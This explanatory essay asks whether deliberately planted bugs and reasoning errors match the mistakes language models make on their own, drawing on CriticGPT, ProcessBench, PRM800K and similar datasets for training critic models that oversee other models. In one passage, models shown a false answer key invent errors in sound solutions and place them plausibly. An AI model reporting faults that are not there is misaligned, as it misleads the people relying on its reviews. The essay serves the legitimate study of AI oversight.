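# Do planted errors resemble the errors language models make?

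## What planted errors are and why critics learn from them

A critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer and points out what is wrong with the answer. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator. Developers use critics during training, to help people grade a generator's work, and after release, to review code or text before anyone relies on it. To train or test a critic, developers need answers with known faults, and the easiest way to get such answers is to insert the faults deliberately. These planted faults are useful only to the extent that they can substitute for the ones generators produce on their own.

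Suppose a user asks for a Python function that takes a list of daily temperatures and returns the length of the longest hot spell, meaning consecutive days above 30 degrees. A generator might misread the request and write this:

```python
def hot_spell(temps):
    days = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t > 30:
            days += 1
    return days
```

The function counts every hot day in the list. For the temperatures 31, 32, 20, 33 it returns 3, where the right answer is 2. No single line looks damaged, and the fault only shows when a reader goes back to the request. Here is a correct answer to the same request after an editor has changed one comparison:

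```python
def hot_spell(temps):
    longest = current = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t >= 30:
            current += 1
            longest = max(longest, current)
        else:
            current = 0
    return longest
```

The editor replaced `>` with `>=`, so a day of exactly 30 degrees now counts as hot. The function still works on any list without such a day.

The misreading is a natural error because a generator made it while trying to answer correctly. The swapped comparison is a planted error because someone put it in on purpose. Editing an existing answer to plant an error is called tampering. The labels depend only on an error's origin, so the same `>=` would be a natural error if a generator had written it while trying to answer correctly, which could easily happen. Tambon and colleagues' catalogue of bugs in model-written functions, summarised in *What is the Difference Between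 Me and You?* (2026), includes both misinterpretations and missing corner cases.

Still, some planting methods can produce only one of these two mistakes. Software engineers have long used mutants, programs with one small automatic edit such as a swapped operator, to check whether a test suite detects broken code. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied almost 15 million mutants at Google and concluded that mutation testing helps to check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the correct algorithm. The misread `hot_spell` is an error of the second kind, because it correctly implements the wrong algorithm.

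Critics are measured by recall, the share of real errors they find, and precision, the share of their reported errors that are real. If a critic makes four comments on the misread function, one about consecutive days and three about problems that don't exist, its recall is 100% and its precision is 25%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorted the reasons that models, including GPT-4o, gave for rejecting correct code: 48.2% were supposed logic errors, 14.1% were violations of requirements nobody had stated, 13.2% were supposed boundary errors and 11.7% were supposed misreadings of the specification. Critics also report misreadings and boundary errors like the two above in code that has neither, so a fair test needs correct answers as well as faulty ones.

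### How OpenAI planted bugs for CriticGPT

In June 2024 OpenAI described CriticGPT, a critic it had trained from a GPT-4 model to find faults in ChatGPT's code. The model is long out of date, but the way OpenAI made its training data is still a good example, because *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes it step by step.

The researchers started with real questions and ChatGPT's answers to them, and kept the answers in which at least half the lines were Python. A contractor from the pool of people who rated answers for ChatGPT's training edited an answer to insert a subtle bug, then explained the bug in writing as if they had just caught it in code review. Because the bug was known in advance, the researchers could use it as a reference error for scoring critiques.

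To check that the bug was hard to find, the contractor then ran an existing critic on the tampered code and had to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three samples. This test is fairly easy to pass. If the samples are independent, a bug that the critic catches with probability *p* each time passes with probability 1 − *p*³, so a bug that the critic catches four times in five still passes about half the time. OpenAI also didn't strictly enforce the rule. Even so, McAleese and colleagues report that the bugs became noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the research team. They twice replaced the critic that contractors worked against, so much of the data was adversarial to ChatGPT and much to an early CriticGPT.

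The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three written by models and one "gold" critique that the team formed from the contractor's own bug description. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or made-up problems, and how good it was overall. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that raters could easily tell when a critique had caught the bug because they had inserted it themselves. The drawback was that contractors tended to overrate their own critiques. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The large majority of the training data came from this tampering procedure, but it also included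 some unmodified answers.

Planting errors by hand is slow and expensive, and McAleese and colleagues named training models to do it as a natural next step, which others have since taken. *SPC* (2025) trains a "sneaky generator" to turn correct steps of a solution into wrong ones, which a critic must then catch. No one has confirmed that the altered step is wrong, so another model finishes the solution several times from each version of the step. The pair is kept only if the original leads to success at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent breaks software by deleting code or reverting past changes, and is rewarded most when a second agent can only rarely repair the damage. That method trains a bug fixer instead of a critic, but it needs planted errors for much the same reason.

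### Why not use the mistakes that are already there?

ChatGPT made plenty of mistakes on its own, but McAleese and colleagues had several reasons for not simply training on critiques of its unmodified answers. Many of those answers contain no severe problem, so critiques of them teach a critic little. Contractors may also be unable to tell whether an obscure claim in a critique is true, and they may fail to spot an important problem that every critique has missed. Style then sways their preferences. When the bug is known, raters can judge critiques more reliably by checking whether they mention it, as with the `>=`. And because the contractors edited ChatGPT's own answers, the code around the bug was closer to what a model writes than code from an existing collection of bugs would have been.

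Two years earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had the same difficulty with summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They wanted to know whether model-written critiques help people find flaws, but people who see many critiques may accept some bad ones, so a higher count of flaws would not prove that the critiques helped. They therefore asked labelers to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and to state the critique they had in mind. Other labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The researchers used the planted flaws only for measurement and trained the critic on critiques that people wrote about ordinary model answers.

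The CriticGPT data offer some evidence that raters agree more when they have a reference error. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique included the known bug than about its other qualities, such as whether it contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the critiques were of poorly rated answers from ordinary ChatGPT data, and agreed significantly more when the answers had been tampered with and came with a description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier ratings explain why critics trained without tampered answers did worse.

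I read the agreement result as support for having a reference error, not for planting itself, because the comparison changes both whether the bugs were planted and whether the raters had a description of them. A natural error can come with a description too. OpenAI had a test set of such errors, made of ChatGPT answers in which an earlier rater had already pointed out a clear problem, and CriticGPT also did well there. Planting is a convenient way to get reference errors in bulk.

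### What "resemble" can mean

Asking whether planted errors resemble natural ones runs at least six comparisons together:

- Are they the same *kinds* of error, in roughly the same proportions?
- Are they equally *subtle*, that is, equally hard to notice?
- Are they equally *severe*? The `>=` slip is easy to overlook and often harmless, while the misread function fails on any list with two separate hot spells.
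- Do they sit in the same *context*? A generator that misreads a request builds the rest of its answer on the misreading. An editor usually leaves the rest intact.
- Is the *prevalence* the same, meaning the share of answers that contain an error at all?
- Is the planted error free of any *trace of editing* that would give it away to a reader who hasn't understood it?

Transfer is how well a skill that a critic learned on planted errors works on natural ones. Researchers can measure it without first settling any of the six comparisons.

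Planted errors can look real individually and still differ from real errors in how often each kind occurs. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) had a model imitate beginners' mistakes, and annotators took 164 of its 196 faulty programs for human work. They even rated the imitations as more plausible than the real students' programs, apparently because each imitation contained a single tidy misconception. But 46.4% of the model's errors were faults in a condition and another 21.9% were boundary faults, while 28.3% of the students' programs fell into a residual "other" category. Covering the right kinds of errors doesn't guarantee transfer either. The errors injected in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) included nearly all the mistakes that the model made by itself, but training on them still failed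 to get the model to correct itself.

Mutants are simpler than real faults, but Google's turned out to be useful. For 1,043 of 1,502 high-priority bugs, Petrović and colleagues found a mutant that the existing tests missed and that the test accompanying the real fix would have caught. If developers had seen that mutant in time, they might have written the test that stops the bug. This is only an analogy for critics, because the bugs came from human programmers and the study was about test suites, but it is a reason not to dismiss a planted error just because it looks artificial.

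The bugs inserted for CriticGPT were placed in real ChatGPT answers, and small models struggled to tell the tampered code from untouched code. McAleese and colleagues nonetheless call the distribution of inserted bugs "quite different" from that of natural errors. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in the test set, but someone had already caught all of those natural bugs, so they were skewed towards easy ones. By contrast, *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, found mutants (bugs planted by making small changes to code) easier to catch than model-written bugs, perhaps because a swapped operator changes one visible token while a model's bug is in code generated to look right.

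An older experiment tests several of these factors one at a time. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a small classifier (not a critic that writes comments) to detect one type of bug, the use of the wrong variable. It was close to perfect on planted bugs like those it had trained on. When they replaced these with real bugs of the same type from GitHub, recall fell by 56% and precision by 7%, so matching the type was not enough. They then kept the same bugs but added a large amount of correct code, to imitate how rare bugs are in practice, and precision dropped to 3%.

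### Training data and test data have different jobs

Planted errors used for training need to resemble real ones only as far as that helps the critic find real errors. If a critic trained on swapped operators can find misread requests, it doesn't matter that the swapped operators were unrealistic. An unrealistically high rate of bugs can even help, because raters waste less time when nearly every answer contains one. He et al. took this view. They trained their detectors first on about 150,000 planted bugs of each type, then on a few hundred real bugs mixed into a much larger amount of correct code, and they chose not to test on planted bugs.

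A critic's recall on planted errors predicts its recall on real ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Software engineers in the 1970s relied on the same assumption when they seeded programs with known bugs to estimate how many unknown ones remained. If testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 real ones, the estimate is 40 / 0.8 = 50 real bugs, of which 10 are still hidden. But if real bugs are harder to spot and the testers catch only half of them, there were 80, and 40 are still hidden.

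Precision is more fragile still. Write *π* for the prevalence, *r* for the share of faulty answers that a critic flags, and *f* for the share of correct answers that it flags wrongly. Then the share of its flags that land on faulty answers is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose a critic flags 90% of faulty answers (*r* = 0.9) and 5% of correct ones (*f* = 0.05). If half the answers are faulty, about 95% of the ones it flags are faulty. With the same *r* and *f*, that share falls below 1% when there is one faulty program for every 2,000 correct ones, a ratio that He and colleagues cite for real code.

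A planted test set can also understate precision, because the tester knows only about the planted errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), each test document contains exactly five planted errors, and any other finding counts as a false positive, even a correct report of a defect already in the document. Traces of editing, by contrast, raise scores. Human raters checked 50 of the contradictions that a model had planted in research papers for *Beyond Imitation* (2026) and found that 34% did not flow coherently from one sentence to the next. The paper argues that this should make its test easier, so the poor scores of current review systems are stronger evidence of their weakness. That seems right, but a high score on the same test would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

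How much this matters depends on what the critic is for. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the code reviewer that OpenAI later built for everyday use. For automated checks during training, they prioritize catching errors and tolerate false alarms. For the reviewer that developers see, they prioritize precision, and want a comment only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. That reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's Codex had written entirely by itself. A test set with a bug in every answer can't be used to measure how often such comments would be right.

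## Collecting errors that models made by themselves

Comparing planted and natural errors requires a set of natural ones, which take more work to collect. An editor who plants an error knows where it is, but someone collecting natural errors has to find the faulty answers, locate the error in each, and confirm that it is an error.

Suppose a team wants 300 natural errors from a generator that makes an error in 5% of its outputs. If the team could recognise every faulty output, it would need 300 / 0.05 = 6,000 outputs. If its screening catches only 60% of the faulty outputs, it needs 300 / (0.05 × 0.6) = 10,000. If experts then throw out 30% of the outputs caught because they can't agree on what is wrong, it needs 300 / (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7), or about 14,300.

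More outputs are usually easy to generate, so which errors the screen catches matters more than how many. Suppose half of the generator's errors are crashes and half are misread requests, and the screen catches 90% of the crashes but 30% of the misreadings. It catches 60% of the errors overall, but the 300 collected errors will consist of 225 crashes and 75 misreadings. Someone who planted errors in these proportions would plant too many crashes, and generating more outputs wouldn't fix this. The most direct check is to read a random sample of the outputs that passed the screen, but this is slow. In the 10,000-output example, 200 errors remain among 9,700 passed outputs, so a reviewer would have to read about 970 of them to find 20.

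### Complaints, failing tests and later fixes

The easiest natural errors to collect are those people have already reported, because nobody has to search for them. OpenAI's natural test set for CriticGPT came from such reports. Someone still has to confirm each report, since people also complain about correct answers. People also report only the errors they notice. Someone who runs the misread `hot_spell` on a whole summer will probably see that the result is too long, but the `>=` slip could go unnoticed for years.

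For code, a team can run each program against a set of tests, keep the programs that fail, and trace each failure to the faulty lines. Once the tests exist, most of the work is tracing the failures. A test with the temperatures 31, 32, 20, 33 exposes the misreading but not the `>=`, which needs a test with a day of exactly 30 degrees. Collections of failed programs therefore underrepresent errors in cases that nobody thought to test, which are the errors where a critic would be most useful.

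Some errors that tests miss turn up later, when a developer fixes them. In *Already Fixed, Too Late*, Vago (2026) paired 1,258 code changes that introduced a bug with the later changes that fixed it, across 90 open-source repositories. The median fix came after 16 days, but 18% took more than 90 days. The quick fixes were often for slips such as a wrong default value or a missing null check, while the bugs that lasted for months included race conditions and mishandled state. If developers fixed a new model's bugs at the same pace, a team that collected the fixes after one month would miss 39% of the bugs that developers would eventually fix, including many of the more intricate ones.

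Vago works for Qodo, which sells an automated code reviewer, and a bug counted only if that reviewer flagged it. The collection therefore contains only errors that this reviewer can find, so it can't be used to measure the reviewer's recall, which would be 100% by construction. The study also wasn't limited to model-written code, so a team copying the method would first have to work out which changes a model wrote.

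### ProcessBench: experts mark the first faulty step

Most mathematics problems in common test sets have a known final answer, so a program can sort right answers from wrong ones. Finding the mistake inside a wrong solution still takes a person who can follow the argument. That person usually marks only the first faulty step, because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution gives *x* = 2 where it should give *x* = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still lead to the wrong result.

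Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this method to build *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions, and also looked for faulty steps in solutions with correct answers. They took problems from four existing test sets, ranging from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some models split their work into many tiny steps and others wrote long paragraphs, so the researchers had another model redraw the step boundaries and dropped any solution whose final answer changed. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

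The labellers had doctoral-level mathematical training and had to pass an exam first. Even so, they hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution independently. If they disagreed, more experts labelled it until three gave the same label. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five experts gave the same label.

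Discarding these solutions also biases the sample. Solutions that experts argue about are probably harder than average, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the errors that remain are relatively clear-cut. Even among the remaining solutions, experts often disagreed at first about which step was wrong. The first three labellers agreed on only 47.8% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of correct GSM8K solutions.

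The most useful result for anyone collecting errors concerns the solutions with correct final answers. Many of them contained a faulty step anyway:

| Problem source | Solutions in the set | Correct-answer solutions with a faulty step | Share of all faulty solutions that had a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 3% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 16% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 24% |
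| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 34% |

A team that kept only the solutions with wrong answers would have lost 521 of the 2,221 faulty solutions, or 23%.

### What a filter on final answers misses

ProcessBench contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers by design, so the loss in ordinary use could be larger or smaller. Let *a* be the share of solutions with a correct final answer and *q* the share of those that contain a faulty step. Wrong-answer solutions make up 1 − *a* of the total, and nearly all of them contain an error, so the filter misses a fraction

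*aq* / (*aq* + 1 − *a*)

of the faulty solutions. With Omni-MATH's *q* of 0.518, that is 34% when half the answers are correct and 67% when 80% are. A generator that gets 80% right would probably make fewer hidden errors too. But unless *q* falls quickly as generators improve, a larger and larger part of their errors will sit behind correct answers.

Newer models still make such errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions, one each from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions chosen to be hard for current models. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Those 24 made up 22% of all the faulty solutions, close to the 23% in ProcessBench.

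The errors were mostly minor, however. Eight were in reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the answer. Only two solutions reached the right answer through an invalid argument. In one, the model was asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. It answered "lowers" because the *amplitude* falls, but the frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass.

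The two projects also count errors differently. ProcessBench includes missing justifications that affect a solution's validity, whereas Yeadon and colleagues didn't mark a plausible claim as false just because the model hadn't fully supported it. So the drop from 51.8% to 16% can't all be due to progress. Losing 22 harmless slips to the filter hardly matters for a critic that should only prevent wrong answers, but the missing errors are a serious gap for one that reviews proofs or any other work where people will rely on the reasoning.

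One way to fill the gap is to run a critic over answers that have already passed, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that raters had called flawless. A person then checks whatever the critic flags. This can find errors that both people and answer keys missed, but only those the critic can detect. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to separate the 24 correct-answer solutions that were faulty from the 130 that were clean, without seeing the reference answer. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed) was 0.586, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. That average includes some fairly weak models, however. On the full set of solutions, the best of the eight flagged 73% of the faulty ones and only 4% of the clean ones, so a strong critic can save reviewers a lot of reading.

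### Finding the faulty step by sampling continuations

Expert labels are expensive, so several groups have tried to locate errors without them. The best-known method comes from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used it to train a process reward model, a model that scores each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. To label a step, Wang and colleagues cut the solution off after it, had a model finish the solution several times, and checked how many of the continuations reached the known answer. If seven of eight continuations succeed from step 1, six from step 2 and none from step 3, the method marks step 3 as the first faulty step. The version that they used for training counts a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds.

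They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search, which tests the middle of the solution first, then moves to the later half if any continuation succeeds and to the earlier half if none does. A ten-step solution then needs about four tests, or 32 continuations.

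This method measures whether a model can still reach the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right. A continuation can repair a faulty step or reach the answer by luck, and a sound step can look faulty because the problem is too hard for the model that finishes it. Taking more samples can make faulty steps more likely to pass as sound. If continuations recover from a certain faulty step 5% of the time, at least one of four will succeed 19% of the time, and at least one of eight 34%. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern. With four continuations, their labels matched human judgement on 86% of 160 hand-checked steps, but accuracy fell when they took more.

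All 160 steps came from GSM8K, where ProcessBench found few errors in solutions with correct answers, so 86% is probably too optimistic for harder problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled 860,000 solutions by sampling continuations, then asked a second model to judge each step directly. The two methods agreed on where the errors were in only about 40% of the data. Labels from sampling may get worse as models get better at checking their own work, because a model that repairs a mistake can still reach the right answer, which makes the faulty step look correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes this overestimate to reflection and tries to correct for it.

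The bias carries over to models trained on the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on Math-Shepherd's data and another on human labels from a dataset called PRM800K. On ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer but a faulty step, the copy trained on Math-Shepherd located the error in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the copy trained on human labels. The datasets differ in other ways, but one would expect such a gap if training on labels based on final answers makes a model overlook errors that don't change the answer.

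Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking, with their automatic labels beating PRM800K, but they used a different test. They had each reward model pick the best of many solutions and checked only the final answer, which doesn't penalise a reward model for missing errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. They also suggested that PRM800K was at a disadvantage because its solutions came from GPT-4, while their test used open models that make different mistakes. That is a reason to prefer on-policy errors, meaning natural errors sampled from the model under study in the context where it makes them.

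### Keeping the failures that look convincing

PRM800K is itself a large collection of natural errors. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built it at OpenAI from solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for problems in MATH. They thought that labelling obvious mistakes would waste their labellers' time, so for most of the project they chose solutions as follows:

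1. Sample many solutions to each problem.
2. Score them with the current process reward model.
3. Send people the highest-scoring solutions that have a wrong final answer.
4. Retrain the reward model on the new labels and repeat.

If the answer key is right, the reward model misjudged at least one step in each solution chosen this way. People labelled the steps in order as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. Before starting, a labeller had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. After ten rounds, the team had about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions.

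To estimate how much the selection helps, Lightman and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with a large reward model in place of the human labellers. Choosing convincing failures made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. The strategy therefore seems good for training, but it makes the collection unrepresentative. Before the team adopted it, 85.1% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, and afterwards only 13.2% did. The errors are also unusually hard to detect, at least for one particular reward model.

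*Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 41.6 on 300 PRM800K problems. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. Zheng and colleagues had earlier reported 63.6 for GPT-4o on the ProcessBench solutions to problems from the same source, MATH. Some of the difference may come from labelling rules, because PRM800K's labellers also marked steps as negative when they were merely unreasonable. Still, two sets of natural errors on the same kind of problem can differ a great deal in difficulty, so a planted set might match one in difficulty and not the other.

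OpenAI's rule that a critic had to miss each planted bug at least once had a similar effect. Comparing those bugs with a random sample of natural errors would mix up the effect of planting with the effect of selecting for difficulty. A fair comparison would apply the same selection to both sets, or to neither.

### Long reasoning and agents' work

Natural errors are harder to collect from reasoning models, which write much longer solutions than the ones in ProcessBench, and from agents, which act through tools over many steps. *ReasoningLens* (2026) uses planted errors in its test of long reasoning because natural errors are spread very unevenly across types. It uses GPT-5.4 to remove reasoning traces that already contain errors and then plant a controlled mix of errors in the rest. This gives every type enough examples, but the test no longer shows how often each type occurs naturally. Any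 natural error that GPT-5.4 missed also stays in the test without a label.

Labels can be more reliable for code, because annotators can check each step of the reasoning against what the program actually does, which isn't possible for a physics argument. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) collected traces in which models reasoned through a program's execution to predict its output. The researchers kept the traces with wrong results, and three of them independently marked the statement where the reasoning first departed from the program's behaviour. But they too started from wrong outputs, so they would have missed a faulty trace that happened to predict the right one.

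With agents, it can be unclear what counts as the first error. *ARCHER* (2026) looks for the earliest *causally relevant* error, which may be a bad plan, a wrong input to a tool or a tool call the agent should have made but didn't. Yeadon and colleagues record the first false step whether or not it affected the result, because they consider judgements about causes less reliable. If an agent makes a false but harmless remark in step 3 and deletes the wrong file in step 9, the first error is in step 9 under *ARCHER*'s rule and in step 3 under Yeadon's. A planted error usually has one obvious location, so researchers have to choose a rule before they can compare planted errors with those that models made by themselves.

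*Watch Every Step!* (2024) applies continuation sampling to agents. In comparisons of two actions on a simulated shopping site, the method's choice of the better action matched a rule-based score up to 82% of the time. Few real tasks have a rule that scores every action, so the method is hard to check elsewhere. Developers can also collect the bugs that a coding agent accidentally introduces when asked to add a feature. These errors occur in a realistic context, but finding them again depends on tests.

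### Why the labels need checking

A program can fail a test because the test is wrong. The `hot_spell` request defines a hot day as one above 30 degrees. If the person writing the tests counts a day of exactly 30 as hot, the correct function fails and the `>=` version passes, so the collection wrongly includes the correct function as a natural error and misses the real error in the `>=` version. Tests can also enforce requirements that aren't in the request, and the software that runs them can have faults.

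Answer keys have the same problem. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. They dropped another question, about metal fatigue, because its answer was based on a limit of 10 million load cycles. A limit of 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model that used it would have been marked wrong without making a mistake.

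A wrong answer key can do more harm when a model labels the errors. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models sound solutions together with a false answer described as known to be correct. The models flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they saw the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the error in a step in the middle of the reasoning, not in the conclusion. A collection labelled this way would contain invented errors with plausible locations. When the false key instead matched a solution's own wrong answer, the models flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than with the true key.

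A sensible audit therefore starts with a random sample of both failures and passes. Someone checks each test or reference answer against the original question, and a second labeller marks the errors without seeing the first labels. Even careful labellers will disagree about where an error is. In the physics set, the physicists and a separate panel of models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both marked a step, it was the same step only 51% of the time.

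This disagreement can make natural errors look harder to find than they are. Without the reference answer, eight critic models identified the exact step of the error in an average of 26% of all faulty physics solutions, compared with 38% of the 19 solutions where the physicists, the panel and the final label all agreed. Those 19 errors may have been more obvious, but uncertain labels probably account for some of the difference. Planted errors don't have this problem, so cleaner labels may partly explain why a critic does better on them.

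Labels for the *kind* of error are even less reliable. Yeadon and colleagues asked for them in a pilot study but dropped the question because labellers put about three quarters of the errors into two categories. ProcessBench's labellers didn't have to name a type, because Zheng and colleagues considered the categories too hard to separate. Anyone comparing the kinds of planted and natural errors will often have to classify the natural ones themselves.

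## Comparing the kinds of error

Once a team has collected natural errors, it can check whether its planted errors are of the same kinds and occur in the same proportions. To do so, it has to apply one list of error types in the same way to both sets.

### Labelling both sets the same way

The planted and natural errors should come from the same requests, because the task limits which errors are possible. For example, a program that needs no loop won't contain a loop error. The team then mixes the two sets, puts them in the same format and removes anything that reveals an error's origin, such as a contractor's description of an inserted bug. At least two people label each error independently.

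Hiding the origin matters because many errors fit more than one type. A labeller might call the `>=` in `hot_spell` a swapped operator if they know an editor planted it, but a misunderstood boundary if they know a generator wrote it. The two sets would then look different even though they contain the same error.

Two labellers will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose each labeller gives one label to 20% of the errors, a second to 30% and a third to 50%. If they guessed in those proportions, they would agree 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 38% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.68. A kappa of 0 means they agree as often as they would by guessing, and 1 means they always agree.

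The team may also need to correct the natural shares for how it found the errors. If it can estimate what fraction of each type its screen catches, it can divide each count by that fraction. In the earlier screening example, this turns 225 crashes and 75 misreadings back into 250 of each.

### Measuring the difference in proportions

Suppose the labellers arrive at these shares:

| Type of error | Planted | Natural |
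|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison or boundary | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong variable | 30% | 30% |
| Misread request | 10% | 50% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If *p*ᵢ is the share of type *i* among the planted errors and *q*ᵢ its share among the natural ones, the distance is

½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| = ½ (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4.

A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the sets have no type in common. Here the team would have to replace 40 boundary errors in every 100 planted errors with misread requests to match the natural shares.

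Small samples make the distance look larger than it is. With ten equally common types and 50 errors in each set, two samples from the same source will differ by about 0.24 on average. With 500 errors in each set, the average falls to about 0.08. To see how much of an observed distance could be chance, the team can pool all the errors, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measure the distance between the groups. If it repeats this a thousand times and almost never gets a distance as large as the original, the sets probably differ.

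Careless labelling has the opposite effect and can make planted errors look more natural than they are. If a fifth of the labels in both sets are random draws from the same distribution, a true distance of 0.4 shrinks to 0.32.

The choice of types matters even more. If the team groups boundary errors and misread requests as "logic errors", both sets contain 70% logic errors and 30% wrong variables, and the distance is 0. If the team instead keeps the original three types, it may find that the planted wrong variables all mix up two function arguments, while the natural ones all use an outdated copy of a value. Splitting wrong variables into these two types raises the distance to 0.7. Splitting types can never reduce the distance, and if every error gets its own type, the distance is 1.

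A reported distance therefore means little without the list of types, and the team should settle on that list before it sees the results. A sensible list for critics separates errors that take different skills to find. For example, misreadings and wrong variables should be separate types, because a critic has to compare the code with the request to catch a misreading but can catch many wrong variables from the code alone.

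### Coverage is a different question

Coverage is the share of natural errors that the planting method produces at least once, regardless of how often. Suppose a team plants 1,000 errors, of which 980 are boundary errors, 10 are wrong variables and 10 are misread requests. Every natural type is present, so coverage by type is 100%. But the distance between the planted shares and the natural shares of 20%, 30% and 50% is ½ (0.78 + 0.29 + 0.49) = 0.78.

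To correct the proportions, the team would do better to plant more misreadings than to show a critic the rare types more often. If the team only repeated the existing examples, ten misread requests would have to represent half of all natural errors, and the critic might memorise them.

Conversely, planted errors can have the right share of each broad type but still not cover every kind of error within a type. For example, all the planted misreadings might confuse units of measurement, with none that overlook a word such as "consecutive".

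Coverage also grows with the number of planted errors. If a certain mistake turns up once in every 1,000 planted errors, a set of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing it and a set of 5,000 has a 99% chance, even though its expected share is the same in both sets. A method that makes random changes may therefore eventually reach high coverage while also producing many errors that no generator would make. Coverage was above 95% in the failed self-correction experiment, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that training will work.

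### Comparing what errors do

For code, researchers can compare how errors behave instead of relying on labels. In the usual method, which comes from mutation testing, they start with a bug that developers have fixed and the tests that fail on the buggy program but pass on the fixed one. They then create mutants by planting errors in the fixed program, and record which tests fail on each mutant. A mutant is coupled to the real bug if at least one test that exposes the bug also fails on the mutant.

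The coupling rate is the share of mutants that are coupled to the real bug. The real-bug detection rate, a behavioural form of coverage, is the share of real bugs for which the tests that expose the bug also catch at least one mutant. A tool that makes many coupled mutants for a few bugs and none for the rest has a high coupling rate and a low detection rate.

The Ochiai coefficient measures how closely two sets of failing tests match. If *F*ₘ is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and *F*ᵦ the set that fail on the real bug, the coefficient is

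|*F*ₘ ∩ *F*ᵦ| / √(|*F*ₘ| × |*F*ᵦ|).

Take the misread `hot_spell` as the real bug and the `>=` version as the mutant, with five tests. Wrong results are in bold:

| Temperatures | Correct result | Misread function | `>=` version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 32, 20, 33 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| 30, 31 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 31, 32, 33 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 31, 30, 32 | 1 | **2** | **3** |
| 35, 10, 35 | 1 | **2** | 1 |

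Three tests fail on the misread function and two fail on the mutant. Only the fourth test fails on both, so the coefficient is 1 / √(2 × 3) = 0.41. Without that test it would be 0, which shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of tests.

Suppose a mutation tool deletes the `else` branch from the correct function. The count never resets, so the function returns the total number of hot days, just as the misread version does. The two versions pass and fail the same tests, and the coefficient is 1, even though one error came from a mechanical deletion and the other from a misreading.

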